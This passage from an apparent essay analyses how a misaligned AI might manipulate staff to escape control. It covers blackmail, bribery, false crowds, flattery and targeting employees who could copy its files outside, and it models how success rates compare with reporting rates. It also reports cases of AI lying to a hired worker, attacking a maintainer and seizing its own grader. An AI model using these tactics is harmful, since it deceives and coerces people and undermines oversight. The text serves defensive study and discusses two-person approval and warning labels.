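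This is a good argument against expecting a takeover, but a weak one against expecting a system to use the four levers, because they take little effort. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was trying to get one small change accepted, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get marks. A system with such a small aim doesn't need to take over, but it might well send a second reminder or mention that everyone else has approved.

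Modest aims limit how far a system would go. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suggests that an AI that had seized its own grading system might take its reward and lose interest in further control, or might decide beforehand that the risk was too great. But he also says a small theft could grow, because a system that has to hide it may need to compromise the whole company to avoid getting caught, and then keep going to protect its position.

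Advanced systems also might not pursue any aim very consistently. Grace imagines one that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It makes plans and forecasts but doesn't search for strange new ways to profit. Such a system might still pester customers, since human salespeople do, but it would be much less likely to spend a year building false identities for a single request.

Grace's point about trade is harder to assess. People get most of what they have by selling their work and buying what others produce, and she expects AI labour will usually be sold the same way. An AI that could buy what it wanted would have little need to threaten anyone. But she also expects the AI's owners to keep the proceeds, and a system with no income can't pay. It could offer its labour directly, for example by finishing an engineer's overdue report in return for a favour, but its owners already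 get that labour free.

Trade doesn't rule out hostile aims either. In an earlier interview with Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman said that one way an AI might take over is by offering technology to countries that cooperate with it. A country could get a good deal and still help the AI gain control of everyone else.

### Payment, trust and doing without people

When a system wants something reasonable from a person, honest argument is the obvious first choice of several methods, because she has no cause for resentment if she later learns everything. Honest argument works badly for requests that she has good reason to refuse. For example, an AI that openly asks an engineer to copy its files to an outside server reveals its plan to him.

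People who would never be persuaded can still be hired, provided the job looks ordinary. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, researchers from Christiano's own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, had the model hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve one of the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. The researchers helped the model, so it wasn't acting independently, but the worker did solve the puzzle. The lie had made further questions awkward, since asking them would have meant doubting a customer's disability.

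RentAHuman, a site that launched in 2026, goes further by letting AI agents hire people for physical errands. Services like this make the contractor at the front desk easier to arrange. They wouldn't help much with a bribe, because someone who sells a company secret risks prison and will want a lot of money.

Trust may be the strongest alternative to the four levers. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that users would have excellent reasons to believe a persuasive AI, unlike a salesman, because it would nearly always be right, and that they would struggle to notice the one occasion when something was off. This fits Sabour and colleagues' experiment on harmful choices, in which a chatbot with a hidden aim did as well without special psychological tactics as with them.

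A system could also avoid people altogether. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano's second lecture listed manipulation campaigns alongside cyberattacks, new weapons and the takeover of robots. OpenAI's agents got their high marks by controlling the grading system, so they didn't need to persuade a grader. This complicates the argument about levers, because greater intelligence might make a system better at exploiting embarrassment, but it would also make the system better at hacking and so less dependent on embarrassment.

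Nobody has measured these methods against one another, so the table gives only rough judgements.

| Method | Cost to the system | Reliability | Risk of exposure | Damage to later cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest argument | Very low | Good only for reasonable requests | High if the request is improper | Very little |
| Payment | Money it may not have | Good for errands, poor for betrayal | Low for errands, high for bribes | Little |
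| Flattery and trust | Months of useful work | Probably good | Low at first | Severe if discovered |
| Action without people | Technical skill | Depends on security | Depends on monitoring | Severe if discovered |
| Awkwardness | Low, apart from finding a human to ask | High in person, low by email | Low | Small |
| Exposure | Finding a secret | Uncertain | Lower if the victim is ashamed | Severe |
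| Irritation | Almost nothing | Low per attempt | High | Grows with each attempt |
| Crowd pressure | Several convincing accounts | Moderate | Rises as targets compare notes | Severe if discovered |

Awkwardness works better for a system that people trust, because people find it harder to refuse someone who has been helpful. Threats and pestering destroy the goodwill that the other methods depend on, though this matters less to a system that expects to be switched off soon. Grace points out that AI systems already have a disadvantage as employees because people can't verify their values, so an assistant that developers caught making threats might never get another chance.

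All the methods that involve people are vulnerable to what Adam Elkus calls "friction" in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis. He borrows the word from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for the way the world resists plans, and says other people are its greatest source. For example, before the invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin depended on informants and officials who told him what he wanted to hear. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to trick the software that manages them into raising fares. Elkus expects that people would also cheat an AI that tried to cheat them.

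Elkus is probably right about large conspiracies, where the AI would depend on hundreds of people to report honestly on one another. His objection matters less when the AI needs only one thing and can check it immediately. A blackmailed engineer could hand over a false password, but the AI would find out as soon as it tried to log in. Elkus says that his objections don't decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

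### Whom it would approach

The most likely targets are people who can do something the system can't do for itself. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) considers an AI that a company uses internally while still developing it. Employees make the final decisions, and some can widen the system's access or copy it to an outside server. Staff in many roles would talk to it every day, so it would have many people to choose from.

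Among those with access, Dassanayake and colleagues single out people with something to hide, whom the system could blackmail. Such companies also attract very ambitious staff, a few of whom might breach security for an enormous reward. Others might come to believe that the AI can suffer and deserves its freedom. Unlike blackmail victims, these people would be acting in good faith, so they would keep helping without pressure and might recruit their friends.

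### Succeeding before anyone reports it

The risk of exposure can matter more than the success rate. Imagine a system that approaches people one at a time for a password. Each attempt succeeds with chance *p*. If it fails, the target reports it with chance *d*, and the report ends the campaign. Otherwise the system moves on to the next person. Only a success or a report can end the campaign, and on each attempt these have chances *p* and (1 − *p*)*d*. The chance that a success comes first is therefore

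*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the system never runs out of targets, and that people who comply don't report it in time to matter. The table shows some invented values.

| Success per attempt (*p*) | Reports per failure (*d*) | Chance of success before a report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

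The methods in the first two rows are equally persuasive, but cutting the reports from one failure in ten to one in a hundred quadruples the chance of success. The third row could be an irritating method that works five times as often as the first but gains almost nothing over it, because five times as many people report it. An irritating method has to be very effective to make up for the complaints, whereas when an awkward request fails, the target may see nothing worth reporting.

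The system needs only one success here because a single password gives it access. If it needed two people to comply, it would have to succeed twice before the first report, and its chance would be the square of the figure in the table. The chance would fall from 0.67 to 0.45 for the quiet method, and from 0.17 to 0.03 for the method in the first row. Requiring two people to approve anything dangerous is therefore a good defence, especially against methods that people report.

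Assuming unlimited targets overstates the advantage of the quiet method, which works by letting the system keep trying, for about 34 attempts on average. If only ten people have the password, the chance of success falls to 0.18 with quiet failures and 0.12 with the more frequent reports, so being quiet helps much less. A small company with three administrators gains some protection from having so few people to approach.

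Approaching people one at a time gives the company a chance to react. A system that contacted a hundred people at once could get the password before anyone read the first complaint, even if its messages were annoying, though the company might still change the password within the hour. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because colleagues share the same training and habits, so a trick that fails on one may fail on most of them.

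### Warnings and labels

These reporting rates depend on whether people recognise manipulation when it happens. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) tested an interface that labels suspect messages in a chatbot conversation, explains how each manipulative tactic works and what hidden purpose it may serve, and tracks the tactics as the conversation goes on.

The researchers had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, and some of them saw the interface's warnings. Those who did shifted their beliefs towards the chatbot's objective 78% less than those who didn't. The people who saw the warnings also considered the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical and reliable.

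This is a large effect, but the researchers had built the chatbot and knew what it was hiding. A company trying to protect its staff from an unfamiliar system would have to work out what that system was hiding. The 78% also measures beliefs rather than compliance, and telling students that they could refuse made little difference in the phone-search experiment.

Earlier research gives other reasons for caution, some of which the DISARM researchers mention. Disclosure can make people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust, as it seems to have done with the passengers whose adviser admitted to a bonus. People may also notice manipulation but go along with it because nobody has told them what to do instead. A guilt trip is harder to correct than a false fact, which a warning can replace with the true one.

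A warning's appearance affects whether people use it. The researchers first interviewed 12 people who had tried a prototype. They liked short labels under the messages, and one said the labels explained a feeling of being pushed somewhere by the chatbot. They mostly ignored a panel beside the conversation that listed every tactic in detail. The interface also added little when the manipulation was already obvious, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

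Labels should therefore help least with threats and pestering, which the target has already noticed. Someone being pestered needs a way to mute the sender, and someone being threatened may need a lawyer. Labels could help much more with a false crowd if they showed that five apparently independent users had the same owner. But that requires information about the accounts, because the messages themselves may look innocent.

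False alarms are another difficulty. If 1% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones, only about 15% of its warnings will be correct. People might learn to ignore the warnings, or come to distrust good advice. The experiment couldn't show how people would react to months of warnings about an honest chatbot, because everyone in it was talking to a manipulative one.
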